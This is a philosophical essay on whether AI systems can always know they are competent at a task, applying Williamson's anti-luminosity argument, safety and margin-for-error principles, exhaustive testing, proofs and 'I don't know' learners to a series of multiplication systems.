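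The support for Margin is that test results barely distinguish neighboring systems. In 1,000 trials, S₄₉₀ should get 950 products right on average and S₄₉₁ should get 949.9. This difference of 0.1 is tiny compared with the standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 6.9. If each system took its own random test, the better one would score higher about 48.4% of the time and the worse one about 47.5% of the time. If they took the same test, there is about a 90% chance that it would include none of the 81 products on which they differ, and their results would then be identical.

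So if S₄₉₀ believes that it is competent, S₄₉₁ could very easily have formed the same belief on the same evidence and been wrong. By the safety requirement, S₄₉₀ therefore doesn't know that it is competent.

A stricter rule doesn't help. Suppose a system must get at least 962 out of 1,000 right before it believes that it is competent. S₄₉₀ will reach this score about 4% of the time, and S₄₉₁ almost exactly as often. False beliefs are much rarer under this rule, but whenever S₄₉₀ reaches 962, it does so through luck that S₄₉₁ could just as easily have had.

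The cold morning example follows one woman throughout, while S₄₉₀ and S₄₉₁ are two systems. But training usually involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so a model with S₄₉₀'s success rate could easily have turned out like S₄₉₁.

Someone might reply that the weights and the success rate are fixed once training ends. In *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, Mahtani (2008) argues that Williamson's case for margins fails when the relevant quantity has the same value in all close cases. If S₄₉₀ could not easily have had a different success rate, "S₄₉₀ is competent" could not easily have been false.

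An example from Weatherson suggests that whether someone knows something depends on whether their way of forming beliefs could easily have led them to a false one. Mr Davis guesses that 193 + 245 = 438. This could not have been false, but he still doesn't know it, because he is bad at carrying hundreds and could easily have guessed 338. If S₄₉₀ comes to believe that it is competent after scoring 950 or more, and that it is incompetent after scoring less, it will wrongly believe that it is incompetent about 46% of the time, even though its weights never change.

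This answer doesn't cover every rule. If S₄₉₀ suspends judgment after a low score, it never believes anything false about its competence. Its belief after a high score is then unsafe only if other models that use the same rule count as similar cases. It seems natural to count them, since the rule would lead them to false beliefs, but Mahtani's objection has some force here.

### What generalization error contributes

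A method's average error rate does not by itself entail any margin for error. Suppose a method misjudges 50 of the 4,991 systems, an error rate of about 1%. If all 50 have success rates of around 80%, the method makes no mistakes near the border, and S₄₉₀'s belief may be safe. Another method might misjudge only S₄₉₁. Its error rate would be a fiftieth as high, but that one mistake would make S₄₉₀'s belief unsafe.

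A low error rate isn't enough for knowledge either. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets and believes it will lose is almost certain to be right, but many philosophers deny that, before the draw, they know it will lose. Adler (2005) uses a variant of the lottery case in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio* to argue against the view that knowledge is a matter of having a high ratio of true to false beliefs.

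The argument therefore needs the safety premise, which comes from epistemology, not learning theory. Learning theory contributes the claim that neighboring systems get nearly the same evidence. It also shows that a method based on random tests makes most of its mistakes near the border.

Further from the border, a system can know that it is competent. S₂₉₀ has a success rate of 97% and would typically score about 970. S₄₉₁, which is incompetent, would score that high only about 0.1% of the time, and S₂₉₀'s nearest neighbors are all competent. The argument gives no reason to doubt that S₂₉₀ can know it is competent, let alone that S₀ can.

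More testing narrows the band of systems that can't know. But even 100,000 random trials can't reliably distinguish S₄₉₀ from S₄₉₁, because their expected numbers of successes differ by only 10, while each count has a standard deviation of about 69.

The conclusion also applies only to knowledge. Berker calls a condition *lustrous* if anyone in it is always in a position to *justifiably believe* that they are. Justified beliefs can be false, so they need not be safe, and a parallel argument against lustrous conditions would fail. If S₄₉₀ scores 970, it may be reasonable for it to believe that it is competent, even though it doesn't know that it is.

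### Competence without evidence

A much simpler argument also leads to the conclusion that competence is not luminous. Suppose that S₀, with its success rate of 99.9%, has never multiplied anything and has no information about how well it would do. It is competent but seems not to be in a position to know that it is.

A system can also have misleading evidence. Suppose S₀'s only information about itself is a set of old articles about how badly language models do arithmetic. It could reasonably conclude that it can't multiply. People can be in a similar position. *Very Improbable Knowing* (Williamson 2013) discusses an examinee who answers questions on English history and thinks he is just guessing. His answers are all correct because he once took lessons on the subject, which he no longer remembers taking. Philosophers disagree about whether he knows the history. But he is certainly competent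 at answering the questions, since that only requires getting enough of them right, and he is aware of no evidence that he is competent.

These examples can involve systems that are almost perfect. They depend on what it takes to be in a position to know, but not on safety, margins or borders. For an example to work, the system must still not know that it is competent after doing what it is in a position to do. Lacking the belief isn't enough. If S₀ had 1,000 results in its memory, 999 of them correct, and underrated itself because it never looked at them, it would still be in a position to know that it is competent.

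Whether an untried system is in a position to know what it can do depends on whether it may try first. On a strict reading of "in a position to know", it may not, and the example works. On a looser reading, it may run some multiplications, just as the man in the windowless study may walk to a window.

This reply works less well against the series of systems, because S₄₉₀ has already tested itself and the test was not enough. Still, the simpler examples show how different competence is from the conditions whose luminosity Williamson attacked. Competence looks more like having hands than like being in pain, and having hands is one of Berker's examples of a condition that is plainly not luminous.

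### Is it a sorites?

A sorites is an argument that uses many small steps to reach an absurd conclusion. For example, someone might argue that adding one hair never stops a bald man from being bald, so a man with a full head of hair is bald. Williamson's argument also has many small steps, and Wai-hung Wong thinks it makes the same mistake.

According to Srinivasan, Wong derives Margin from two premises. The first, which nobody disputes, is that if the woman knows that she feels cold, then she feels cold. The second is that if she feels cold at one moment, she feels cold at the next. This is an ordinary sorites premise, and applying it repeatedly leads to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon. Srinivasan replies that there are other ways to argue for Margin, and that Williamson's argument relies on safety instead.

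Weatherson explains why Margin is not itself a sorites premise. Margin supports the inference from *knowing* that one feels cold to *feeling* cold a moment later. Repeating the inference requires a step from feeling cold to knowing it, which only Luminosity allows.

According to Berker, Williamson accepts that if the support for Margin disappears once all the vague words have sharp boundaries, it probably came from their vagueness. In the series of systems, "competent" has a sharp boundary at 95%, so the sorites premise "if Sᵢ is competent, so is Sᵢ₊₁" is plainly false of S₄₉₀. But the support for Margin remains, because S₄₉₀ and S₄₉₁ still get almost the same test results. Even "believes" can be made sharp by having each system store its verdict as a single bit.

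### Nearby falsehoods and nearby false beliefs

A more serious objection is that safety is weaker than Margin, because Margin excludes all similar cases in which a proposition is false, while safety excludes only those in which someone also believes it.

In Berker's example, someone looks at a green leaf on a tree and knows that she is looking at a green leaf. The leaf could easily have been brown, but then she would not have believed that it was green. Her belief is therefore safe, even though what she believes is false in a very similar case.

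Égré (2006), in *Reliability, Margin for Error and Self-Knowledge*, puts the difference in symbols. If K means "one knows that", B means "one believes that" and □ means "in every similar case", then:

Safety: Kp → □(Bp → p)
Margin for error: Kp → □p

The second implies the first, but not the other way round. Weatherson, Berker and Jonathan Vogel all use this gap against Williamson. The woman might stop believing that she feels cold in the same millisecond that she stops feeling cold. Then she never has a false belief, and the last of her true beliefs might be knowledge. Williamson could block this by adding the premise that if she believes it at one moment, she believes it at the next. But this really is a sorites premise, because it implies that she still believes it at noon.

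Srinivasan thinks that a weaker premise will do. Even if the woman stops believing that she feels cold at exactly the right moment, there is a very similar *possible* case in which she feels as she actually does a millisecond later, when she no longer feels cold, but still believes that she does. This is because people tend to believe the same things in very similar situations. If I look at a jar of 1,000 marbles and think it holds a lot, I am disposed to think the same about a jar of 999. So if the woman's belief stops on time, it does so by luck.

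Berker had already rejected a premise like this one. Applied enough times, it implies that someone could feel as if she were at the center of the sun and believe that she feels cold, and he doubts that there could be such a person. Srinivasan replies that each step moves a little further from the original morning, so this case is very remote from it. She can also imagine such a person, for example someone who has undergone prolonged psychological priming, or someone whose philosophical view of the mind makes her distrust her own judgments about what she feels.

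Vanrie (2020), in *Some Problems with the Anti‐Luminosity‐Argument*, argues that nobody, including Srinivasan, has yet given a successful version of the argument. He says that the version stated in terms of belief implicitly assumes that sufficient similarity is transitive, so that if A is similar enough to B, and B to C, then A is similar enough to C. This is false, because a long series of small changes can add up to a large one.

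The argument about competence seems to avoid these problems. It compares S₄₉₀ directly with S₄₉₁, so it doesn't rely on transitivity, and it doesn't require a general claim about what creatures like us tend to believe. If the two systems take the same random test, they get identical results about nine times in ten, and when they do, they reach the same verdict because they use the same rule.

Some of the critics accept the argument for conditions like this one. Berker thinks it shows that one isn't always in a position to know that the temperature *outside* is below a certain level. A person might stop believing that it is below that level at exactly the right millisecond, but only by luck, because people sense temperature roughly. Weatherson also accepts the argument for states that do not "present themselves" to the person in them, such as knowing where to buy the best Guinness. A success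 rate over 810,000 products is surely more like the outside temperature than like a feeling of cold.

### When the belief is part of the state

With feelings, it may be no accident that the belief stops when the feeling does. In Weatherson's example, Mr Davis's feeling cold is also his belief that he feels cold. Berker needs only a weaker connection, on which anyone who has done everything they can to decide whether they feel cold will not believe that they feel cold unless they do. If there is such a connection, Srinivasan's similar case is not possible, because the woman cannot have the feelings of the next millisecond and falsely believe that she feels cold.

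Srinivasan answers this with a stronger safety requirement, also from Williamson, that is stated in terms of confidence. Under this requirement, someone knows p only if p is also true in similar cases in which they are almost as confident of it, even if they are no longer confident enough to believe it. Suppose that belief requires 80% confidence. In the last millisecond in which the woman feels cold, she is just over 80% confident that she does. In the next, she no longer feels cold, and her confidence is just under 80%. She isn't confident enough to have a false belief, but she is almost as confident as before of something that is now false, so by this requirement she didn't know that she felt cold a millisecond earlier.

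Berker thinks this asks too much. He imagines measuring feelings of cold in "freezons", which fall from 50 at dawn to −50 at noon. The woman's confidence that she feels cold falls with them, from 100% to 0%. At 30 freezons she stops feeling cold, and her confidence reaches 80%, the point at which she stops believing that she feels cold. Her beliefs could hardly be more reliable, he says, so it would be "daft" to call her last belief that she feels cold unreliable. He compares her to a warning light that turns red above a certain temperature. Such a light can be reliable even though no real light changes color instantaneously.

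Srinivasan is not convinced that the woman is such a good judge. She compares the woman to Henry, whose confidence that a glass is at least half full always equals the fraction of the glass that is full. When the glass is obviously only a fifth full, he is still 20% confident that it is at least half full. Henrietta, who watches glasses drain, does better. Her confidence that a glass is at least half empty stays near zero until it almost is, then climbs steeply and reaches 80% exactly when the glass becomes half empty. But just before then, she is 79% confident that it is at least half empty when it isn't, and would sometimes act as if it were.

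In a third example, Mirra sees a row of real barns with a row of fake ones behind it. She is 70% confident that the first row are barns, which is just enough for belief, and 69% confident about the second. It would be odd to say that she knows the first row are barns. This example seems more persuasive than the one with Henrietta, because one could reasonably say that Henrietta does know.

Srinivasan allows one exception. If Henrietta's confidence jumped from 0% to 80% at exactly the halfway point, the condition would be luminous for her. Srinivasan thinks such jumps are very implausible in creatures like us, but they are easy to arrange in a computer. This is one reason the number in a memory location looked like a good candidate for luminosity.

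Jumps don't help with competence, however. A system can be programmed so that its confidence in its own competence goes from 0% to 100% when its test score reaches 950. But the jump depends on its test score, not its success rate, so S₄₉₁ would become just as confident if it got the same score.

The idea that belief is part of the state is also weak when applied to competence. A feeling of cold and the belief about it occur at the same time and might be a single brain state. But S₄₉₀'s competence consists in getting 769,500 products right, and its belief that it is competent is not one of those answers. A belief can *affect* competence, since a system that thinks it can't multiply might refuse to try, but this would not make the belief change at exactly 95%. Competence at judging one's own competence comes closest to an exception, because there the beliefs are the performance, but any one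 belief is still only one of many outputs that determine the success rate.

The same goes for Schwarz's proposal that Williamson's argument fails for any condition that people can believe they are in, without inference, only when they really are in it. Feeling cold may be such a condition, but a system can easily have an immediate and false impression that it is good at multiplication.

### Knowing that one knows

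According to the *KK principle*, anyone who knows something knows that they know it, so if S₂₉₀ knows that it is competent, it also knows that it knows this. The principle amounts to saying that knowledge itself is luminous, and Williamson rejects it for much the same reason. Knowing that one is competent requires some distance from the nearest incompetent case, and knowing that one knows this requires some distance from the nearest case in which one doesn't know it.

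Suppose that each level of knowledge requires a margin of 2 percentage points. To be competent, a system needs a success rate of 95%. To know that it is competent, it needs at least 97%, and to know that it knows, at least 99%. To know that it knows that it knows, it would need 101%, which even a perfect system cannot reach. The 2-point margin is only an illustration, and better tests would reduce it, but each new level would still require a higher success rate.

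Williamson argues that someone can know something even though, on their own evidence, they almost certainly don't know it. He calls this *improbable knowing*. His main example is someone looking from a distance at an unmarked clock with a single hand. Suppose the hand has one position for each minute, and the viewer can only tell where it points to within 5 minutes. If it points at 4:00, the most she can know is that it points somewhere from 3:55 to 4:05. But she can know this only if it points at 4:00. If it pointed at 4:01, she couldn't rule out 4:06.

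As far as she can tell, the hand could be at any of 11 positions, and she knows that the time is between 3:55 and 4:05 at only one of them. If they are all equally likely on her evidence, the probability that she knows it is 1/11. In general, if the viewer's margin is h positions, the probability is

1 / (2h + 1)

With one position per second and the same eyesight, h is 300 and the probability is 1/601.

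The effect is weaker for competence. Suppose that a system's success rate is 97% and that it can tell only that the rate is between 95% and 99%. In steps of 0.01 points, there are 401 possible rates. The probability that it knows that its rate is in exactly this range is 1/401. But it would know the less specific claim "I am competent" at any rate of 97% or more. These rates make up 201 of the 401 possibilities, so the probability that it knows it is competent is about 50%. The probability is higher for systems with higher success rates, and it reaches 100% at a success rate of 99%. So in this model, a system that knows it is competent may have only about an even chance, on its own evidence, of knowing it, but the chance can't be much lower.

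Jérôme Dokic and Paul Égré defend the KK principle by questioning another of Williamson's arguments against it. In that argument, the short-sighted Mr Magoo is looking at a tree. His eyesight is so poor that he can know the tree isn't i inches tall only if it isn't i + 1 inches tall either. Magoo knows this, and he also knows whatever follows from what he knows. He can see that the tree isn't 0 inches tall. If the KK principle is true, he knows that he knows this, so he can work out that the tree isn't 1 inch tall. By repeating this reasoning, he would come to know that the tree has no height at all, which is false. Williamson concludes that the KK principle is false.

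Égré explains that this reasoning treats two kinds of knowledge as one. The premise about Magoo's eyesight applies only to what he knows *by looking*. He knows by looking that the tree isn't 0 inches tall, but he knows that it isn't 1 inch tall by *reflecting* on his eyesight, so the premise can't be applied again and the reasoning stops after one step. On this view, perceptual knowledge needs a margin for error, but reflective knowledge may not, and someone who knows something by looking can always know that they know it. Égré compares this to moving from seeing that it is raining to judging "I see that it is raining", which seems to require no further evidence.

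This is a good reply to the argument about Magoo, but it is harder to apply to competence. A system infers that it is competent from its test results rather than perceiving it, and it has to use the same results to judge whether it is far enough from the border to know. If systems always moved from "I am competent" to "I know that I am competent", S₄₉₁ would do so too after a lucky score, and both of its beliefs would be false. Even S₂₉₀ may get a score that leaves it unclear whether its rate is 97% or 96%.

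Égré accepts that it is an empirical question whether people who feel cold always know that they do. But he thinks people who know something are more likely to know that they know it than people who feel cold are to know that they feel cold. Dokic (2014), in *Feelings of (un)Certainty and Margins for Error*, suggests that people's feelings of certainty about what they perceive normally track how safe their judgments are. A language model's stated confidence would have to track safety in the same way, and it is often much too high.

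Doubts about Williamson's cold-morning argument don't necessarily rescue the KK principle either. *Anti-luminosity* rejects the argument but still offers a counterexample to the principle. *Knowing to infinity* describes two opposite views in the current debate. One is that whenever people know something, they also know that they know it, and so on at every further level. The other is that people never know anything at every level. With a constant margin of 2 points, the second view would be right about competence, because at the third level even a system that never made a mistake would need a score above the maximum.

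## Whether exhaustive testing, proof or trying makes competence always knowable

A test of 1,000 products gave S₄₉₀, the last competent system in the series, almost the same evidence as it gave its incompetent neighbor, S₄₉₁, so S₄₉₀ could not know that it was competent. A better source of evidence might solve this problem.

### Running every input

Suppose S₄₉₀ always gives the same answer to the same prompt. It runs all 810,000 products, which takes two and a quarter hours at 100 products a second, and a program marks the answers. It gets 769,500 right, exactly 95%. S₄₉₁ does the same and gets 769,419 right. The two systems now have different evidence, and each can reach the correct verdict by comparing its score with 769,500. S₄₉₀'s belief that it is competent is safe, because its score could not have come from a lower success rate. The marking must be perfect, though, since one right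 answer marked wrong would reverse S₄₉₀'s verdict.

Exhaustive testing leaves no unseen inputs to generalize to, so the system only has to look up what happened rather than predict what it will do.

Researchers can already test small networks on every possible input. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 small neural networks whose weights a language model had written from plain-language descriptions, without any training. One of them performs five operations on pairs of 8-bit numbers. It has 327,680 possible inputs, and the researchers tested them all in 4.5 seconds and found no errors. Another network works out the day of the week. The language model had got one constant wrong, so the network was a day off for every date. After a correction, it was right for every date from 1600 to 2399.

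A complete record covers only the system and conditions that produced it. If further training changes the weights, or the prompt uses "times" instead of "×", the system has to infer that its old score still applies.

Exhaustive testing also may not settle what a system can do if its outputs are randomly sampled. If a system has a 95% chance of getting each product right, its score on a complete run typically varies by about 0.024 percentage points (√(0.95 × 0.05 / 810,000)). That is more than twice the difference between S₄₉₀ and S₄₉₁, so one complete run of each wouldn't be enough to reliably distinguish two such systems. Distinguishing them would require many repeated runs or access to their output probabilities.

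Even without random sampling, a large model may not repeat its answers exactly. *Sable* (2026), a paper on proving cryptographically that a server ran a given model, points out that results can change with the low-level software, the number of requests processed together and the order in which numbers are added. If one token changes, every later token may change too. A record of the model's answers on one server might therefore be slightly wrong for another.

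Some ranges are also too large to test exhaustively. There are about 8.1 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and testing them all at a million a second would take about 2.6 million years. If the range includes numbers of any length, no test can be complete.

### Proving that a system is competent

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has run. For example, a routine might sort a list by inserting its items one at a time into a growing sorted part. With one item, the sorted part is in order. Each insertion keeps it in order, because the routine puts the new item after everything smaller and before everything larger. The routine inserts each item exactly once, so the finished list contains the original items in order, however long it is.

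The proof relies on what every run of the routine has in common, so it needs no sample and no assumption that new lists resemble old ones. It does need the right definition of success. A routine that always returned an empty list would also produce sorted output, so the proof must also show that no items go missing.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved 12 of their 15 networks exactly right over a stated range, one of them after the correction to its constant. One network checks 16-digit card numbers, of which there are 10¹⁶. The researchers showed that its internal values could pass through only 145 states, and checked those instead of running every number. Another network, which finds genes in DNA, has only three reachable memory states, so checking the moves between them covers sequences of any length.

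A proof about a program may fail to describe the machine that runs it. Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, treats the validity of proofs and of implementations as separate matters. In neural networks, rounding can cause such a mismatch. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that standard 32-bit arithmetic computes the sums inside a network exactly, in any order, if the sums stay small enough. This guarantee does not extend to 16-bit arithmetic, which many large models use.

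The proofs also show where a network stops being reliable. One network that finds shortest paths is exact for distances up to 4,096 and returns 4,096 for anything longer, with no sign of error. On a path with steps of length 5, the researchers predicted that it would first fail at step 820, where the distance is 4,100, and it did.

Nobody can yet do this for a large language model. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) call the verification of neural networks an open problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The competition's tasks included an image network with 138 million parameters and image transformers with two or three layers. Many tasks were only to determine whether a small change to a given input, such as slightly altered pixels in a photograph, could change the network's output. On one set of image classifiers, the winning program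 did not answer 2,994 of 60,000 such questions within 1,000 seconds each.

A system can prove that it is competent without proving that every answer is right. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) defines a "compact proof" as one that bounds a model's expected score, such as its accuracy, over a distribution of inputs. A proof that R is at least θ has this form. But if S₄₉₀ can only find a proof that its success rate is at least 93%, that proof is correct but does not establish competence at θ = 95%. If the available proofs always give a bound two points below the true rate, only systems with a rate of 97% or more can prove that they are competent. Systems with rates between 95% and 97% are then in much the same position as before, even though no chance is involved.

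A proof also requires a formal definition of a correct answer. Multiplication has one, but *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes that it may be unclear what correctness means for a neural network, and that if people could define it precisely, they probably wouldn't need the network. A system that translates poems or summarizes meetings may be competent even if nobody can define a correct output precisely enough for a proof.

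### Rice's theorem

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly, in a finite time, whether it has a given property of a certain kind. The theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, if it depends only on the function a program computes and not on how the program is written. Multiplying every pair of whole numbers correctly is an example, so no test of competence at multiplication works for every program.

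It may still be possible to know whether a particular program is competent. The proof about the sorting routine still holds, because it only has to work for that routine. The theorem also doesn't apply to a fixed network that must answer 810,000 multiplication problems in at most ten tokens each, since running it on all of them would show whether it is competent.

A related result shows that a particular program can always be correct even though a given set of axioms cannot prove it. For any consistent axioms strong enough for arithmetic, one can write a program that, before multiplying x by y, checks the first x possible proofs from those axioms. If one of them proves a contradiction, the program answers 5. Otherwise, it gives the correct product. Since the axioms are consistent, the program never finds a contradiction and always multiplies correctly. But proving this from the axioms alone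 would also prove them consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows is impossible.

This program has a success rate of 100%, so it is far from any border, yet a reasoner limited to the axioms cannot prove that the program is competent. The reasoner might still know this in some other way, since anyone who justifiably trusts the axioms has good reason to trust the program.

### Trying the task

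Suppose someone asks a system to factor 1,022,117. It finds 1,009 and 1,013, multiplies them and gets 1,022,117. If it can multiply reliably, it now knows that it has split the number into two factors, even if it had no idea beforehand whether it would succeed.

A system that succeeds with one number might fail with another of the same size. If it searches at random, it might not succeed with the same number again in the same amount of time. When answers can be checked, a system can test itself without an answer key, but the results cover only the problems it has tried.

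Trying may or may not count as part of being in a position to know, just as the man in the windowless study may or may not be allowed to walk to a window. Smith, in *Is ~K~KP a Luminous Condition?*, adds that if only reflection counts, doing everything one is in a position to do must also mean only reflecting. On that reading, an untried system has done everything it is in a position to do once it has thought about the evidence it already has.

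If trying counts, a fixed, deterministic system with enough time is in a position to know whether it is competent over a finite range. But luminosity has to hold in every possible case, and some competent systems lack the time. A system that computes 100 products a second and will be shut down in a minute can try only 6,000. Another system might learn from each attempt, so by the end of the test its record is mostly about earlier versions of itself.

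### A learner that can answer "I don't know"

A system that cannot tell whether it is competent could decline to answer. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a kind of learner that does this. It receives inputs one at a time, and for each one it must either predict the output to within ε or answer "I don't know". When it answers "I don't know", it then observes the output, possibly with noise. A run fails if any prediction is inaccurate, and the probability of failure must be at most δ. The number of "I don't know" answers must also be limited, so the learner cannot succeed by never making a prediction.

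When the outputs have no noise, the simplest such learner answers "I don't know" the first time it sees each input, memorizes the output, and repeats it after that. For products of two three-digit numbers, it could answer "I don't know" 810,000 times, which amounts to exhaustive testing.

A learner can do much better if it has a list of possible rules. It makes a prediction only when all the rules that fit the results so far agree. Whenever it answers "I don't know", the result eliminates at least one rule, so with |H| rules this happens at most |H| − 1 times. With 20 candidate rules about carrying, a system could learn to predict its successes after at most 19 such answers. Li and colleagues describe a bar where one customer starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a peacemaker is there too. Ten customers can form 1,024 groups, but there are only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the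 owner needs to answer "I don't know" at most 89 times.

The guarantee of accuracy holds only if the true rule is on the list. If the system also fails whenever the second number is 739, and no candidate rule includes this exception, all the remaining rules may give the same wrong prediction.

Such caution can also make a system answer "I don't know" almost every time. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum discuss a class of problems in which exactly one input differs from all the others in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*. Suppose a system knows that it fails on exactly one of the 810,000 products, but not which one. If it must never make a false prediction, it may have to answer "I don't know" 809,999 times. If it is allowed one mistake, it can predict success every time and be wrong once. It knows from the start that its success rate is above 99.999%, so it can know that it is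 competent without being able to guarantee success on any particular untried product.

A system could treat its own competence in the same way. Under a suitably strict rule, S₂₉₀, with a success rate of 97%, could usually answer "yes" when asked if it is competent, while S₄₉₀ and S₄₉₁ would nearly always answer "I don't know". Such a rule makes false claims of competence rare. But it cannot make competence luminous, because S₄₉₀ is competent and answering "I don't know" does not put it in a position to know that.

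### No borderline cases

Williamson's argument needs a gradual series of cases, and some kinds of system may not form one. Suppose a factory makes circuits that either multiply perfectly or always answer 5, and could not easily make anything in between. One correct three-digit product is then enough to know that a circuit is competent, because no incompetent circuit would have produced it. The two versions of the day-of-week network were like this, since one got every date wrong and the other got every date right.

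Setting θ at 100% does not create such a gap, because a system that gets every product right can have a neighbor that fails on just one of the 810,000. Even where a gap exists, it does not help a circuit that has no test results and cannot get any.

Some competences are too trivial to have a border. At θ = 0%, every system is competent at every task, since no success rate is below zero. Producing some output is almost as trivial. A system that writes "yes" when asked whether it can produce any output has just produced some, but it might produce nothing in response to another prompt. Competence at θ = 0% could be luminous, since every system always has it, but knowing that one has it isn't useful.

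### Information that self-assessment cannot use

A system can also be unable to know about a competence because the relevant information does not reach the part that judges its work. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, distinguishes three kinds of information: what a system contains, what it uses to decide which conclusions to keep, and what is available to its self-assessment. An agent is epistemically akratic if it believes something while also believing that its evidence does not justify that belief.

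In Agolli's main example, an AI agent has reached 1,000 conclusions, and a reviewer has warned it that the reasoning behind each is probably faulty. The reviewer is right about 900 of them. The agent has an internal signal that is present for 95 of the 100 sound conclusions and 45 of the 900 unsound ones, and it keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present. It therefore keeps 140 conclusions, 95 of them sound. If each sound conclusion it keeps earns 1 point and each unsound one loses 1 point, it scores 50. Giving up every conclusion would score 0, and keeping them all would score −800.

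The agent has some competence at deciding which conclusions to keep. But a self-assessment based only on the reviewer's record will reject all 140. The result would be different if the self-assessment could use the signal, or a record of how often the conclusions the agent kept turned out to be sound.

Agolli does not claim that any current system is like this. There is evidence that models contain information about their errors that their self-reports do not reflect, and some evidence that an internal measure of confidence affects whether they keep an answer when someone challenges it. No study has yet shown a signal that tracks sound reasoning, affects which answers the model keeps and is unavailable to its self-assessment. The example still raises a problem for a system that can read its own memory, because the memory could contain information about the system's competence that the system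 cannot use.

Smithies's *Mentalism and Epistemic Transparency* distinguishes two senses of being in a position to know something, and whether such an agent is in a position to know about its competence depends on which is meant. Someone is in an *epistemic* position to know something if they meet all the conditions that concern their evidence. They are in a *doxastic* position to know it if they can also use that evidence to form a suitable belief. Suppose I see a precise shade, red-48, but could easily mistake it for red-47. On Smithies's view, my experience justifies believing that I am seeing red-48, though I may be unable to form that belief in the right way. If the agent's signal counts as evidence, the agent may similarly have evidence of its competence that it cannot use.

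Smithies argues that Williamson's argument rules out at most doxastic luminosity. The woman on the cold morning may not notice any difference between two moments, but if she feels cold at only one of them, her evidence differs between them. This reply applies less well to S₄₉₀, because the woman's feeling is itself her evidence, while S₄₉₀'s evidence is its test results, which may be identical to S₄₉₁'s.

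However, the two systems have different weights. If S₄₉₀ can read its weights and they count as evidence, then its evidence and the rules of arithmetic together determine its exact success rate. S₄₉₀ could then be in a position to know that it is competent, if we ignore its limits in calculating and in telling similar cases apart. But by such a generous standard, anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic is also in a position to know every theorem that follows from them.

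### Justified belief and probabilities

Competent systems cannot always even *justifiably believe* that they are competent, so competence is not lustrous. The argument from safety does not establish this, but misleading test results do. S₄₉₀ often scores below 950 out of 1,000, and its evidence then suggests that it is not competent. Even S₀, which fails on only 810 products, could draw all of them in a test of 1,000 different products and score 190. This is extremely improbable, but a lustrous condition allows no exceptions.

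Smithies also considers *strongly* lustrous conditions. Someone in such a condition can always justifiably believe that they are in it, and someone not in it can always justifiably believe that they are not. Justified beliefs about whether one is in a strongly lustrous condition can never be false, because someone with a false one would also be in a position to justifiably believe the opposite, and so to justifiably believe a contradiction. Competence judged from a sample is not strongly lustrous, since S₄₉₁ could score 970 and justifiably but falsely believe that it is competent.

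Sven Rosenkranz proposes that having justification is luminous. On his view, one has justification for a claim when one is not in a position to know that one is not in a position to know it. Smith agrees that the usual argument fails against this condition, but offers a revised argument that he thinks succeeds. If Rosenkranz is right, having justification to believe "I am competent" would be luminous, but S₄₉₁ could have that justification without being competent.

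A system may be able to know something weaker about its success rate. If S₄₉₀ gets 950 out of 1,000 right, Hoeffding's inequality puts its rate above 90% at 95% confidence, so it may know that it is competent at θ = 90%. But a system whose true rate is exactly 90% would have the same difficulty at that threshold.

S₄₉₀ could also calculate how likely it is to be competent given its score. If it treated all success rates as equally likely before the test, a score of 950 would make the probability slightly less than 50%. S₄₉₁ would get the same result from the same score, and both would be right about what their evidence supports. The calculation needs only the starting assumption and the score in memory, so a system may be able to know the result very securely. That could be enough to decide whether to accept a contract or use a calculator, but a system that knows it has about an even chance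 of being competent does not thereby know that it is competent.

### The claim that survives

A system can have any ordinary competence, such as multiplying three-digit numbers correctly 95% of the time, without being in a position to know that it does. If being able to find out by trying does not count as being in a position to know, an untried system is enough to show this. If it does count, a better example is a system that lacks enough time to test itself and has no proof or other adequate evidence. Neither example depends on the safety requirement.

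Given the safety requirement, if systems judge their competence by testing themselves on random samples, and their success rates form a gradual series, some systems just above the threshold cannot know that they are competent, however carefully they consider their results. This does not apply to a fixed, deterministic system that has a complete, correctly marked record of its performance on a finite range of inputs, or a proof that its success rate is at least θ. Among systems that all have such a record or proof and can use it, competence could be luminous.
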